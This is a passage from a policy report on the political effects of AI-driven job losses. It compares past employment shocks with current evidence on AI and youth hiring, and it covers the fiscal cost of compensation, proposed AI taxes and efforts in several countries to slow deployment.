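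The response in Germany was much weaker. *The Effect of Trade on Workers and Voters* (Dippel, Gold and colleagues, 2022) found that imports from China and Eastern Europe up to 2009 raised support for nationalist parties, while exports to them lowered it. INET's summary of the research, *The Economic Mechanism Behind the Populist Backlash to Globalization*, uses data from 408 counties. An increase of €1,346 per worker in net imports reduced total employment by about 3.2 per cent and raised the far right's vote by only 0.12 points. The damage to local labour markets alone would have raised it by 0.21 points, but other effects of trade, perhaps a wider choice of goods, partly offset this.

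For each euro of imports, Colantone and Stanig's estimate is more than a hundred times the German one. The two estimates use imports over different periods, which explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that Germany had no sizeable far-right party before 2013. Each point the far right had gained from imports by 2009 became two further points for the AfD in 2017. Unlike Colantone and Stanig, Dippel and colleagues found that low-skilled factory workers accounted for most of the reaction. After Germany cut unemployment benefits and loosened job protection between 2003 and 2005, the link between trade and voting grew stronger, both where imports did damage and where exports created jobs.

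Regionally concentrated job losses therefore make local upheaval more likely, but Weimar Germany is evidence against concentration as a cause of regime breakdown. Unemployment was high in industrial cities across the country, and falling demand also hurt shopkeepers and farmers elsewhere. When only some regions lose jobs, the others can fund support for them and outvote them, so concentrated losses are probably less dangerous to the constitution than widespread ones. But Finland's losses were also widespread, and its politics stayed calm.

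### Whom people blame

Whom people blamed explains the form of their protest well. Chinese workers marched to their city governments, South Africans protested against their municipalities, and East Germans protested against the Treuhand. Many unpaid Russian workers could not work out who was responsible and did not protest.

Blame explains the severity of the instability less well. East Germany is the strongest counterexample. One national agency, the Treuhand, made the decisions, and nearly everyone knew its name, yet unrest was limited and the agency's effect on the PDS vote had disappeared by 1998.

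Research on industrial robots suggests that automation can affect politics even when people have no clear culprit to blame. Governments don't sign treaties to let in robots, yet Western European districts more exposed to them moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. People in the exposed jobs were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and felt they had less influence on politics. These parties could blame others, such as immigrants and the European Union.

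In the United States, robots instead reduced turnout in presidential elections by an estimated one million voters. Chinese imports had no effect on presidential turnout and raised turnout in House elections. The American result fits Javeline's finding in Russia that people are less likely to act when they don't clearly know whom to blame.

### New jobs for the young

Creating jobs for young people may not be enough for a region to recover politically as its displaced workers retire. The strongest evidence comes from the United States, where places exposed to Chinese imports had regained their lost jobs by 2013, with many of the jobs going to young adults and immigrants, but still moved towards Donald Trump in 2016. In Saxony-Anhalt in 2026, the AfD made some of its largest gains among young men, although unemployment was only about half the East German rate of 1994.

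Finding work for displaced workers may matter more. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) follows laid-off workers in seven European countries, using the same method for each. Danes and Swedes lost the least income. Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese lost about three times as much, mainly because fewer of them found another job. French and Austrian workers were in between.

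Voting did not follow the same order. Portugal had no radical-right party in parliament until 2019, by which time such parties were already strong in Denmark and Sweden. Helping displaced workers into new jobs clearly protects their incomes, but it doesn't reliably stop established parties from losing votes.

### Democracy and one-party rule

China is the only one-party state in the table, and it survived the layoffs. This is weak evidence that dictatorships absorb job losses better. East Germany's one-party state fell in 1989, when nearly every adult had a job.

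Research on budget cuts does not settle the question. An early version of Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and Anarchy* found that autocracies and democracies responded to cuts in broadly similar ways, but the published version finds a link between cuts and unrest only in democracies. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence. Censorship could also hide unrest in a dictatorship, as the missing newspaper reports on the Liaoyang marches show.

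In Finland, Sweden, Poland and Hungary, voters removed the governments that had presided over the job losses. The new governments mostly continued the cuts and market reforms, and politics stayed within the rules. The chance to remove a government seems to calm people even when policy hardly changes. Weimar Germany is the strongest evidence that elections alone do not protect a democracy, but its elections stopped deciding who governed in 1930, when chancellors began to rule by presidential decree.

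Russia's breakdown also began among its political leaders. Like Weimar Germany, Russia was a young democracy with a president in conflict with parliament. Mass hardship made these conflicts worse, but a revolt by the unemployed did not end the constitutional order in either country.

### Why these comparisons prove less than they seem to

Eight cases are too few to separate seven explanations. Poland and Russia, for example, differed in many ways besides state capacity. The Polish, Hungarian, Russian and East German cases are not independent, because their job losses all came from the collapse of the same economic bloc. Finland also lost much of its trade in that collapse.

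The report also includes these cases because they are well known, and researchers write more about places where something dramatic happened. Spain lost nearly a fifth of its jobs after 2007 and had large protests and new parties, but kept its constitution. Including more countries like Spain would make regime breakdown look rarer. But a country that has just lost many jobs may seem calm only because too little time has passed. Someone writing a report in 2000 would have considered both Sweden and East Germany lasting successes.

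The pooled studies cover many more elections, but most of the evidence on trade comes from comparing regions. Colantone and Stanig compare regions of the same country in the same election, so their estimates leave out anything that shifted the vote across the whole country. Kenworthy reports in *The right-wing populist challenge* that the average vote share of right-wing populist parties in rich democracies rose from 1 per cent in the 1980s to 14 per cent in the early 2020s. A 0.7-point gap between regions cannot explain that 13-point rise.

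National trends in populism also follow economic crises. *Globalization and Populism* (Docquier, Guichard and colleagues, 2022) examined 628 elections in 55 countries over sixty years and found that populism peaked after each major crisis, reaching its highest level after the crisis of 2007 to 2010. But a crisis also destroys savings, ruins banks and forces governments to cut spending, so we cannot tell from these peaks what job losses alone would do. If a quarter of jobs disappeared across a whole country, there would be no unaffected region to use as a comparison or to pay for the losses.

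## How job losses from AI would differ from earlier ones

No country has yet had an employment shock that researchers can trace to AI. US unemployment fell from 4.5 per cent in November 2025 to 4.0 per cent in November 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). Part of that fall came from people leaving the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026).

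Companies attributed 208,000 American layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but only about 1,200 of them in the last month, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). The total is about 0.1 per cent of the labour force, and American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a normal month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the total with 319,000 construction jobs that Goldman links to data centres. The layoff count is a poor measure of AI's effect because some firms blame AI for redundancies that have other causes, as the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out, and because firms that stop hiring have no layoffs to report.

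### Young people who are not hired

The clearest signs that AI is affecting jobs are in hiring. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

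These economists do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) think AI is not the cause, because vacancies in exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms.

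A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, French firms hired 28 per cent fewer people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts in March 2026 than in November 2022, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. In the least exposed occupations, they hired 7.5 per cent fewer. Fewer permanent contracts also ended, because people with jobs held on to them. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

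In Canada, by contrast, the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4.0 to 3.3 per cent) than in jobs that AI could more easily take over (from 3.2 to 3.0 per cent), according to Statistics Canada figures reported in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Tariffs and fast population growth are probably among the reasons young Canadians are having a hard time, and similar forces may account for part of the American and French gaps.

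None of the three studies found a wave of layoffs. If AI caused the gaps, the first people it harmed were those who were never hired, and no count of displaced workers includes them.

### How large could the losses become?

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman regards the layoff wave as delayed and expects the present market, with few hires and few layoffs, to last another year. In 2025 the bank estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers over about ten years, which would be a slow shock, between small and large in size. The economist Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical, calculating in 2024 that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 5 per cent of the economy's tasks within a decade. Models can do far more now than they could then, so the better argument for slow change is that firms take years to reorganise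 around a new technology.

At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Its members put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. These forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and job losses would come later, but if the group is right, a mass shock within a few years is a real possibility. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how many people who expect AI to advance this quickly worry less about jobs than about war or losing control of AI.

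### Graduates and city-dwellers

The earlier job losses mostly affected factory workers, miners and builders. The French occupations most exposed to AI include translators, journalists and financial analysts, who mostly live in large cities. Large cities have many employers, so their shops and schools are less likely to fail when one industry declines. The American and British evidence about declining places is therefore a weaker guide to job losses from AI than to steelworks closures.

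Early exit, the policy that helped Poland, Hungary and China, would also work less well. It relied on many displaced workers being nearly old enough for a pension, so it could not help people in their twenties. Most unemployment insurance pays nothing to people who have never had a job, and short-time work does not cover them either. Young graduates who cannot get a first job would be closer to the young unemployed in South Africa, or to the Gulf citizens whom Hertog describes waiting for government posts that no longer exist. Displaced older workers would still need help, since Goldman finds that losing a job hurts people aged 35 and over the most (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

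Graduates may also be harder to ignore. They vote more than other people, and many know how to run a campaign or write to a newspaper. When their prospects were poor, they have sometimes turned to radical politics or protest. Nazi students won control of Germany's national student union in 1931, when graduates had poor prospects. In Tunisia, graduate unemployment was over 20 per cent in 2010, and many graduates joined the protests that brought down the country's dictator in January 2011. Neither case proves that jobless graduates cause a breakdown, but the quiet of Poland's pensioners and Russia's unpaid factory workers is a poor guide to how graduates would behave.

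### Many industries at once, and the next job too

Imports from China hurt particular industries, so other parts of the American economy kept growing and eventually created jobs in the same towns. AI could affect banking, law, media, software and public administration within the same few years. Finland after 1990 is a closer comparison, because every industry there lost jobs. But Finland recovered by devaluing its currency and selling more abroad. Rich countries could not all do that if they lost office jobs at the same time, because their customers abroad would also have less to spend.

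This difference damages the Danish system most, because flexicurity works only if other employers are hiring. If AI can also do the job a displaced worker retrains for, or learns to do it during the course, a generous benefit with a time limit only delays poverty.

Whether displaced workers can find other jobs depends on which tasks still need people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes three stages. In the first, AI is a tool that makes workers more productive. In the second, it can do some essential tasks alone, but others still need a person, and displaced workers can move to those. In the third, it can do every essential task, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Most earlier technologies stopped at the second stage. Care, building and repair work would probably be the last to be automated,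 so for some years a displaced accountant might be advised to train as an electrician. That would protect income better than status, and many people would resent it.

### Speed: what the pandemic showed

Job losses from AI could come faster than the American losses to Chinese imports, which took seven years or more, because a company can switch on new software in every office on the same day, although companies usually don't. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions, and that they expected only a moderate loss of jobs over the next three years.

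The best evidence on whether governments could keep up with rapid job losses from AI is from 2020. In March and April of that year, the United States lost about 22 million jobs to lockdowns, more than one in eight. European governments mostly paid employers to keep their staff, while the American government mainly sent money to individuals.

| | What the government paid | People covered at the peak | Cost |
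|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Short-time work, 60% of lost take-home pay at first, later up to 80%, more for parents | Nearly 6 million | About €22 billion in 2020 |
| Britain | "Furlough", 80% of wages up to £2,500 a month | 8.9 million | About £70 billion over 18 months |
| United States | Extra unemployment benefit, at first $600 a week | Roughly 30 million claims | Nearly $900 billion, with ordinary benefits |
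| United States | Three cheques of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400 per adult | Most households | About $800 billion |

In 2020 Germany used a wage-support scheme it already had. Britain had to create one, announcing furlough on 20 March and taking claims a month later. Unemployment in the European Union rose by little more than a percentage point. In the United States it reached almost 15 per cent, yet poverty fell from about 12 per cent in 2019 to under 8 per cent in 2021 on the measure that counts government aid. The weak point in the United States was administration. Many state unemployment offices had computers too old to work out a percentage of each person's pay, so Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits. About three-quarters of eligible workers could then get more from benefits than from their old job. Government auditors later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion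 and $135 billion.

A rich state can replace the incomes of a tenth of its workers within weeks if it accepts crude methods. It is less clear that it could do so for ten years. During the pandemic, most people expected the jobs to come back, interest rates were close to zero, and few blamed the unemployed. Short-time work makes sense only for jobs that will return, so in East Germany it did little more than delay unemployment.

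In 2020, India's government could reach an enormous number of people but could afford to give them very little. It gave free grain to about 800 million people and paid 500 rupees a month, about $7, into the bank accounts of some 200 million women for three months. Meanwhile, millions of migrants who had lost their work in the cities set off for their villages, many on foot.

### Which countries are exposed

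The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries, 40 per cent in middle-income ones and 26 per cent in the poorest. These figures include jobs in which AI could make workers more productive. The jobs more likely to suffer made up 33, 24 and 18 per cent of all jobs, respectively. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that models predicting which occupations are vulnerable produce widely different forecasts, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than any single percentage.

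China lies between the groups. More than a fifth of its workers still farm, and chatbots won't replace them. But nearly three in ten work in industry, and China installs more than half of the world's new factory robots each year. It also produces more than 12 million graduates a year and already has too few office jobs for them. Workers laid off in the 1990s could blame their factory or their mayor, but a graduate who can't find a first job has no former employer to protest against. That may make protest rarer, but it also leaves the central government with no manager or local official it could punish to calm public anger.

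In India most people work on farms, in small shops or on building sites, and by the IMF's method AI could affect only about a quarter of jobs. The technology industry employs close to 6 million people, about 1 per cent of the workforce. Losing all those jobs would be a small shock to employment, but the industry earns more than $200 billion a year from abroad, and its employees buy flats and pay a good part of the income tax in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad.

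The Philippines is more vulnerable. Its call centres and back offices employ about 1.9 million people, around 4 per cent of the workforce, and bring in about 8 per cent of GDP. If an American bank replaces its Manila call centre with AI, the bank keeps the savings and the Philippines loses both the wages and the export earnings, much as Finland lost its Soviet trade. The country's unemployment benefit replaces half of insured pay for at most two months.

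### What ten per cent would cost

Suppose that AI displaces a tenth of a country's workers and the state replaces half their pay. The yearly cost, as a share of GDP, is

cost = *d* × *w* × (*r* + *t*)

where *d* is the share of workers displaced, *w* the share of GDP that workers earn before tax, *r* the replacement rate, and *t* the share of earnings that the state normally takes in income tax and social contributions. The first part, *d* × *w* × *r*, is the benefits bill, and the rest is lost revenue. Earnings come to very roughly half of GDP in the United States, Denmark and India alike, if one counts the self-employed. Displacing a tenth of workers therefore removes earnings worth 5 per cent of GDP, and replacing half of them costs 2.5 per cent. The lost taxes differ much more.

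| Share of GDP | United States | Denmark | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits at half of former pay | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Tax on earnings (*t*) | about 30% of earnings | about 36% | about 6% |
| Lost taxes on labour | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Total | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Total as a share of government revenue | about 13% | about 9% | about 14% |

The American and Danish totals are close to the 4 to 5 per cent of GDP that West Germany sent east every year in the 1990s, so a rich state can afford them, though West Germans paid higher taxes to fund the transfers. If a quarter of workers were displaced, the cost would be two and a half times as high, or about 10 per cent of GDP in the United States. No government has paid that much to displaced workers for long.

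India's estimated cost is the lowest because the state collects so little tax from wages, but the estimate understates what job losses from AI could cost. Fewer than one Indian worker in twenty pays income tax. If AI displaced the best-paid tenth of workers instead of an average tenth, the state could lose nearly all its income tax revenue, which is about 3 per cent of GDP, and replacing half of those workers' pay would cost much more. The state would also need a way to find and pay them, since its existing unemployment benefit reaches hardly anyone.

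These figures assume that total output does not change. AI could raise it, perhaps by a lot, which would make the same benefits easier to afford. But the gain would appear as profit, which governments tax less than wages. If the whole 5 per cent of GDP moved from wages to profits in the United States, federal corporation tax at 21 per cent would recover about 1 of the 4 percentage points.

### Taxing the income that replaces wages

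Several Americans have proposed taxes on AI itself. In 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per *token*, the small unit of text that AI companies bill for. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 per cent surcharge on token bills, about the rate of an employer's payroll tax, with the money set aside for displaced workers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) also lists objections to such taxes. AI companies decide what counts as a token, token prices fall so fast that any fixed charge soon becomes either too heavy or too small to matter, and a tax on domestic companies favours foreign ones.

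A country without large AI companies has a more basic difficulty, which is that it can lose tax revenue when AI replaces workers. If a Danish insurer replaces claims staff with an American AI service, then for every 100 kroner it used to pay in wages, it might pay 40 to the American company and keep 60 as extra profit. Denmark used to collect about 36 kroner in tax on those wages. It would now collect 22 per cent of the 60, or about 13. The insurer deducts the other 40 kroner as a business expense, and any profit made on them belongs to the American company.

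Wossnig simulated an economy to see which taxes could reach the money AI earns. Robots and computers earn an ordinary return that competition limits, but the owner of the AI model also earns a *rent*, meaning profit beyond what it needs to stay in business. In the simulation, the rent is about an eighth of national output even on cautious assumptions. In a country that imports its AI, taxes on company profits, robots or tokens mostly fail to reach the rent, and so does a wealth tax, because the owners live abroad. The country can reach it by taxing the money as it leaves, for example through a tax on digital sales to local customers or on licence fees paid to foreigners. Without such a tax, foreigners gradually come to own most of the country's capital.

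Growiec and colleagues instead expect AI software to become abundant while the computers and robots that run it stay scarce, so the owners of this equipment would receive most of the income. They favour taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income, or giving every citizen a share of the capital itself. Where the profit goes matters for small countries because Denmark, for example, can tax a data centre on its territory more easily than licence fees, which can quickly move abroad. Both models are theoretical, and today's profits can't yet settle the question because much of the industry is still spending heavily to grow.

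Countries that have tried to tax digital sales have also met resistance from Washington. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it, and India abolished its levy on online advertising the same spring. A government that depends on American AI, defence or customers may find the tax Wossnig recommends the hardest to collect. This weakens the East German precedent most, because the West German companies that had put eastern firms out of business paid tax to the same government that compensated the eastern workers. The United States has no obligation to compensate call-centre workers in Manila who lose their jobs to American AI.

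### States that no longer need workers' taxes

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that job losses from AI would also weaken the state's reason to invest in ordinary people. Modern states educate their people and keep them healthy partly because productive workers pay taxes and staff the army. If AI does the work, the state can get its revenue from AI companies instead. Workers would lose the power to strike too, and Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that elites make few concessions to people who can't threaten them. The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that oil and minerals often leave a country worse governed.

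Equatorial Guinea is one such case. Oil made its average income one of the highest in Africa after the mid-1990s, but most people stayed poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. Russia is another, since oil revenue helped Putin tighten his hold on power. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil states have been about 50 per cent more likely than other countries to be autocracies since around 1980.

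The Gulf monarchies don't fit well with the argument that governments neglect citizens whose taxes and labour they hardly need, because they look after theirs. They also spend more when they fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and Saudi Arabia announced some $130 billion of spending. Bahrain, which had much less oil, relied more on force. So oil rulers do still spend money to keep the peace, but only on people they regard as their own. Economic historians who followed countries over many decades, instead of comparing them at one moment, also found little sign that oil causes dictatorship.

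Norway is the best evidence against the resource curse. It found oil in 1969 and has saved much of the income in a public fund now worth around $2 trillion, while keeping one of the world's most generous welfare states. But Norway had been a democracy for generations before it had oil, and it kept taxing its workers afterwards, so its government never stopped depending on them.

Oil money usually goes straight to the government, while AI profits go to companies, which the government must then tax. This difference could help or hurt stability, but it gives the companies a strong reason to influence the government. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the concentration of capital in technology has already made the industry more interested in shaping its own regulation.

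Drago and Laine understate how well voters can protect their interests when the state doesn't depend on their taxes. Retired people pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, yet the British government protected their benefits through the years of austerity because they vote. South Africa pays grants to millions of people who have never earned enough to pay income tax. The danger is greatest where elections don't decide who governs, or stop doing so. In a rich democracy, displaced workers would still have their votes, as Norwegians did when their country found oil in 1969. But unlike Norway, the state would lose revenue from taxing wages just as it gained revenue from AI, and it would have to get the AI revenue from a few companies with strong reasons to resist.

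## Pressure to slow AI deployment in different countries

Taxes and benefits can make up for lost wages, but they let AI deployment continue. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can also try to stop or delay it.

### The machine breakers

English wool finishers petitioned Parliament to enforce old laws restricting the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on cloth, but Parliament repealed the laws in 1809. From 1811 workers in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire, who claimed to follow an invented General Ludd, smashed knitting frames, shearing machines and power looms. Not all of them objected to new technology. The Nottinghamshire knitters broke a type of frame that their trade had used for two centuries, because employers were using it to make poor stockings at low wages. The government made frame breaking a capital crime, sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and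 hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813.

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England rioted in 1830 in the name of the fictional Captain Swing. Threshing grain by hand had given them winter work, and threshing machines took it away. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied about 3,000 incidents from 1830 to 1832. They located the machines through newspaper advertisements for farm sales and found that riots were about twice as likely in parishes that had them. Those parishes might also have differed in other ways, so the economists used heavy soil as an instrument. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop the machines threshed best, and has no other obvious connection with rioting. The machines still appeared to be an important cause. They led to less rioting where labourers could find other work nearby, and to more where landowners had enclosed the common land.

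After the Swing riots, the courts tried nearly 2,000 people. The state hanged 19, transported about 500 to Australia and imprisoned more than 600. Yet many farmers stopped using threshing machines, and in parts of the south the machines were slow to return. The labourers achieved more than the Luddites had, probably because a farmer could not guard hayricks scattered across his fields the way a mill owner could guard one building.

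Both movements took place in a country where few workers could vote or legally bargain. They are therefore better evidence of what happens when workers have no formal way to object than of what voters in a democracy would do.

### Why politicians attacked trade and ignored robots

By April 2020 Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets, and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) find this odd, because most economists think automation has eliminated at least as many factory jobs as trade has. They also cite the economist Adam Posen's estimate that for each manufacturing job lost to Chinese competition, Americans lost about 150 jobs to similar shocks elsewhere in the economy.

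In their explanation, which does not depend on voters being ignorant, a citizen can ask for two things after a wave of layoffs: a policy that blocks the cause, such as a tariff or a limit on automation, and money for those who lost out. They assume the citizen is also to some degree an *economic nationalist*, someone who wants the country to depend less on others. A tariff on Chinese furniture appeals to such a person because it both saves jobs and cuts imports. A limit on American-made robots also saves jobs, but it handicaps an industry in which the United States leads the world. Economic nationalists therefore agree about tariffs and disagree about robots, so a politician looking for votes will talk about tariffs. Blocking the cause also reduces the need for compensation, so demand for tariffs crowds out demand for benefits.

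Chaudoin and Mangini gave Americans different versions of a realistic news story about layoffs at a car plant. In the four versions, the jobs went to American machines, foreign machines, workers in another American state or workers abroad. People who read about American machines put more weight on benefits, and less on restricting the cause of the layoffs, than people who read about jobs moving abroad. The weight shifted back towards restrictions when the machines came from a foreign firm, and towards benefits when the jobs moved to another American state.

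The experiment measures how people balance the two remedies after reading one article, not how they vote. But if the model is right, AI should affect politics differently across countries. Most leading AI companies are American, so American nationalists have a reason not to restrict them. In countries that buy AI from those companies, nationalists can restrict it both to protect jobs and to reduce foreign dependence.

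### Who wants a robot tax

In 2024 the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35 per cent of those who gave an answer thought it likely or very likely. The share was nearly the same among graduates and people with little schooling, although earlier automation had mainly threatened people with low or middling skills. It varied much more by country, with over half of respondents in Turkey and South Korea thinking it likely, compared with about a fifth in Estonia and Austria.

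The survey also asked about four remedies. These are the estimated shares in favour among people who are otherwise alike in age, sex, education, income and job security. A *robot tax* is a tax on firms that replace workers with machines.

| Remedy | People who fear replacement by AI | People who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | about 60% | about 47% |
| Basic income for everyone | about 55% | about 50% |
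| Retraining | about 53% | over 60% |
| More unemployment benefit | about half | slightly fewer |

Retraining is most popular with people who do not expect to need it. Those who do may doubt that a course will help them in time. Fear affected support for the robot tax more than support for the other three policies. The tax is the only one of the four that would directly discourage firms from replacing people.

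A generous welfare state only partly calms this fear, which is less than the compensation thesis implies. In countries with higher public social spending, people with this fear were less likely to want more unemployment benefit or a basic income, but their support for a robot tax was equally high regardless of spending. Benefits seem to reduce the demand for more benefits but not the wish to keep one's job.

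Support for a basic income falls as social spending rises, even though no country pays one to everyone. So the lack of a full robot tax in any country does not seem enough to explain why support for that tax doesn't fall too. One would also expect this result if people care about the status a job gives them as well as the wage.

A party could also offer a robot tax to voters who dislike welfare, which is harder to do with compensation. People who think that many claimants do not deserve their benefits were less keen than other people on unemployment benefit and basic income, but keener on robot taxes and retraining.

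The OECD survey does not show how much people would give up for these policies, because it asked about a tax without asking anyone to accept higher prices or a less competitive employer. A single round of questions also cannot show whether AI caused these opinions, since people who already distrust business may be quicker both to fear AI and to want to tax it. Most respondents still had jobs, and many will care more about rents or immigration on election day. Politicians could use this demand, but whether they do depends on who can organise it.

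### The United States: power bills first, jobs second

American voters have already voted to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in the elections of 3 November 2026. Voters chose the restrictive side in every case except Harwood, North Dakota. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, some towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Data centres were also an issue in statewide races. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on them, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

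Fear for jobs had little to do with opposition to data centres. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre near their home, compared with 53 per cent who opposed a nuclear power plant. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of water, energy and other resources. About a fifth mentioned traffic and other damage to local life, and a similar share mentioned utility bills and other costs. Far fewer mentioned general worries about AI. Jobs were the main reason for supporting a data centre, mentioned by 55 per cent of supporters.

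Local votes against data centers could still slow AI. Stephanie Aliaga of J.P. Morgan expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays, though she adds that earlier attempts to slow construction were temporary or struggled to advance (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). But a local ban does almost nothing to protect the voters' jobs, because an insurer in Ohio can replace its clerks with software that runs in another state.

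Campaigns over safety are another source of pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency, though only the president can formally declare one. His bill would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has not moved since it went to a committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), but he plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Sanders mentions the loss of millions of jobs, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign centred on human survival. If the bill passed, it would also be the strongest protection for jobs that anyone in Congress has proposed, but it is very unlikely to become law soon because Republicans still hold the presidency.

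Measures aimed at jobs themselves are weaker. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from a Washington research institute, uses the term *brakes* for policies that slow and scrutinise the replacement of workers without discouraging the use of AI in general. The existing ones mostly protect particular professions:

- Illinois has prohibited colleges from using AI in place of community college teachers, and employers from using it in place of mental health professionals.
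- Several states, led by California, require a human decision in sensitive cases, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment.
- Legislators in New York have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or withholding subsidies from them.

Concern for patients or students motivated some of these laws as much as concern for workers did. That probably helped them pass, because patients who want a human therapist are allies for therapists in a way that few people are for displaced accountants.

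Other states require companies to disclose when AI is behind a mass layoff. New York has asked employers about it since 2025, and *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that none cited AI in the first year. Yet American companies often mention AI when they announce job cuts publicly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 such cuts by the end of November, 21 per cent of the year's total. About 21,000 of them came in November, after a quiet October. Employers seem willing to acknowledge AI's role to investors but not to labour departments. California's version of the disclosure rule takes effect in July 2027.

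In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican have jointly proposed a national disclosure rule. Most other bills would help displaced workers rather than keep them in their jobs. Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, from at most 26 in most states, when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Many other bills would pay for training (CBS News, 2026, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*). In the OECD survey, frightened workers liked training less than everyone else did.

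Workers usually rely on unions to block automation. American dockworkers, who can close the ports, struck in October 2024 and won a contract that keeps fully automated terminals out of the East and Gulf coast ports. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI after a long strike in 2023. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reports that journalists at Politico won an arbitration case that forced the company to shut down two error-prone AI tools in May 2026. But just under 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Office workers are therefore the least able to slow deployment, even though they have the most reason to want to.

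### Britain: warnings without a veto

In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of British unions, published a draft bill that would make employers consult staff before using AI to take important decisions about them. Neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor adopted it. Labour's main employment law, which Parliament passed in December 2025, has no rule against replacing people with AI, and the government's AI plan, published in January 2025, is mostly about building more data centres and using the technology faster.

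In January 2026 London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, warned that AI could bring mass unemployment to the capital, where many people work in finance, law and the media. He responded with a task force and free training. Actors have pressed harder, with members of their union, Equity, voting almost unanimously in a December 2025 indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning of their bodies and faces on set. Equity took the result into its negotiations with producers. As in Hollywood, employers need these workers in person, at least for now.

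### France and Germany: delay at the workplace

French law expressly allows employers to dismiss people because of technological change, as Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* points out. Employers must first look for another post for the worker, and larger firms that dismiss ten or more people within a month must draw up a plan to limit the losses. Management must also consult an elected employee committee before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend several AI tools because it had begun to use them before the consultation was over. The company could resume once it had consulted properly, even without the committee's agreement.

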